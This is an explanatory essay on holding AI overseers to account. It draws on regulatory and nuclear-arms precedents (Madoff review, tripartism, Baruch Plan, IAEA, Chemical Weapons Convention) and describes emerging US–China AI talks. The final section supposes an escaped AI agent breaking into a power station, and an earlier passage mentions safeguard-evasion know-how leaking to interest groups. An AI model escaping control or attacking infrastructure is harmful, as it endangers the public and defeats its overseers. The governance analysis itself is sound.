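### Reviewing decisions not to act

Nobody appeals when an oversight body does nothing, because the laboratory has no reason to object and the public doesn't know. The SEC received six serious complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008, and examined or investigated his firm several times without uncovering his fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when his clients' accounts showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. After he confessed, the SEC's inspector general worked out what the agency's staff had missed.

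Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to keep records of their decisions not to act, but these records are useful only if somebody reviews them. Reviewing every decision would take too long, but a random sample can be quite effective. If a supervisor dismisses 100 warnings in a year and five of those decisions are bad, a panel that checks 20 at random has about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. The supervisor won't know which files the panel will open, so every file needs a proper explanation.

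To avoid encouraging needless halts, the panel should check halts the same way it checks rejected warnings, judging each decision by what the supervisor knew at the time.

### Giving public-interest groups a seat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which adds a public-interest group to the relationship between regulator and company. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. If the regulator and the company quietly agreed to ignore a breach, the group could expose the deal or sue.

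Australian workplaces have something similar. Workers elect health and safety representatives who, once trained, can tell colleagues to stop dangerous work or formally require the employer to fix a problem. An employer who disagrees can call in a government inspector. Representatives can therefore act before an inspector notices the danger, and the inspector can correct them if they overreact.

Tripartism would be riskier for advanced AI. Ayres and Braithwaite would let every member of a public interest group see the regulator's information, so someone could join just to learn how to get around a model's safeguards. A few cleared representatives could read the files instead, though other members would have to trust them. Companies may also be less frank in front of a group that could sue them.

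The group itself might grow too friendly with a company, or block everything to impress its donors. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the seat contestable, so that a rival group can take it from one that does the job badly. This works less well when few groups have the necessary skills and several of them depend on the same donors. A competing laboratory could also secretly fund a group that campaigns against its rivals. Two groups with different funders and published accounts would be safer than one. A parliamentary committee with members from several parties could choose them. The regulator shouldn't, because it could pick groups that never criticise it.

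### The Baruch Plan and the veto

An international body able to halt AI development everywhere would be the hardest overseer to hold to account. No electorate could vote it out, and a company it treated unfairly couldn't escape by moving to another country. In 1946, governments considered a body with comparable power over nuclear technology.

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines onward, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, although the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto all its other important decisions.

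The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with countries first banning nuclear weapons and destroying them within three months, then working out controls. He also wanted to keep the veto. The Americans feared that a country that cheated could veto its own punishment, while the Soviets feared that a body with a majority of American allies would run part of their economy when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Dean Acheson, an American official who had helped write an earlier version of the plan, thought the fight over the veto was pointless because a serious violation would probably lead to war whatever the voting rule.

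A UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI treaty would face a similar dispute about which step should come first. The leading country would want to see inspections working before it gave up its lead, and the others would want it to do so first.

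### How the nuclear inspectors work

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has limited powers. Its inspectors check countries' records of nuclear material, install cameras, take samples and report to the agency's director general. A board of 35 countries votes on whether a country has broken its agreement with the agency, and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

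Because inspection is separate from punishment, a corrupt or mistaken inspector can't impose sanctions, and countries take less of a risk by admitting inspectors. But another body must act on the inspectors' findings, and it may not. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and sanctions followed that December. North Korea, however, refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2024 Russia used its veto to shut down the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

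Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another without a vote to approve it. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-country council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. An AI treaty could use the same rule for short emergency halts, with a limit on how many each country could demand, to discourage rivals from using them to delay each other. Yet no member is known to have demanded a surprise inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments may be reluctant to risk wrongly accusing another country.

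### Three designs for AI

Current proposals for international control fall into roughly three groups. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), suggest that several countries build the most advanced AI together, much as Intelsat members jointly owned communications satellites. In the third group, rivals could inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, a precedent that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite.

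| | Treaty body | Joint project | Mutual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | IAEA | Intelsat | 1987 missile treaty |
| Voting | A board votes on violations; five countries can veto sanctions | By investment; the American member began with 61 per cent | None, because each government judges the other |
| Exit | Three months' notice to leave the nuclear treaty | Members could leave and give up their votes | Six months' notice |
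| Who controls the inspectors | The agency, but countries can reject individuals | The project's own managers, unless members add outsiders | The rival government, but the host can object to individuals |

A joint project would concentrate the most power, because the same organisation would build the AI and decide how to use it. Dividing votes according to investment would also let the largest investor dominate. Leaving would be difficult too, since a departing member's scientists would take their knowledge home. Britain helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress cut it off from American nuclear secrets. British scientists used their knowledge from the project to build a bomb, which Britain tested in 1952.

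A treaty body would be less dangerous if it could only inspect and halt, but a country could weaken it by excluding the body's best inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. The treaty could let a country reject a few inspectors a year but require it to accept equally skilled replacements.

Mutual inspection creates no central office for anyone to capture, but it also provides no neutral judge to settle disputes. The United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Inspecting AI would be harder than counting missiles, because a data centre looks the same whether it is running a chatbot or training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines security features in chips, monitoring devices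 attached to them, and information from staff. They warn that most of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested, and that it needs safeguards against abuse. A device that could switch off forbidden training might also let whoever controlled it shut down a rival's hospitals or banks.

Of the three, a treaty body with narrow powers seems best for ordering a halt, provided its inspectors can't extend the halt by themselves. Mutual inspection could start sooner because it needs only two governments.

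### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China are still far from any of these designs. In September 2026 their officials discussed AI during trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks. The White House said that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two presidents also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

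The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more details on 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November where the two presidents were due to advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them. The incident channel would let each side alert the other directly. He did not mention inspections, voting rules or a power to stop anything. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

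An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an American company's escaped agent broke into a Chinese power station and Beijing mistook the break-in for an attack. But the channel works only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments would need to agree in advance which AI incidents require a call, how soon, and which officials have the authority to respond.
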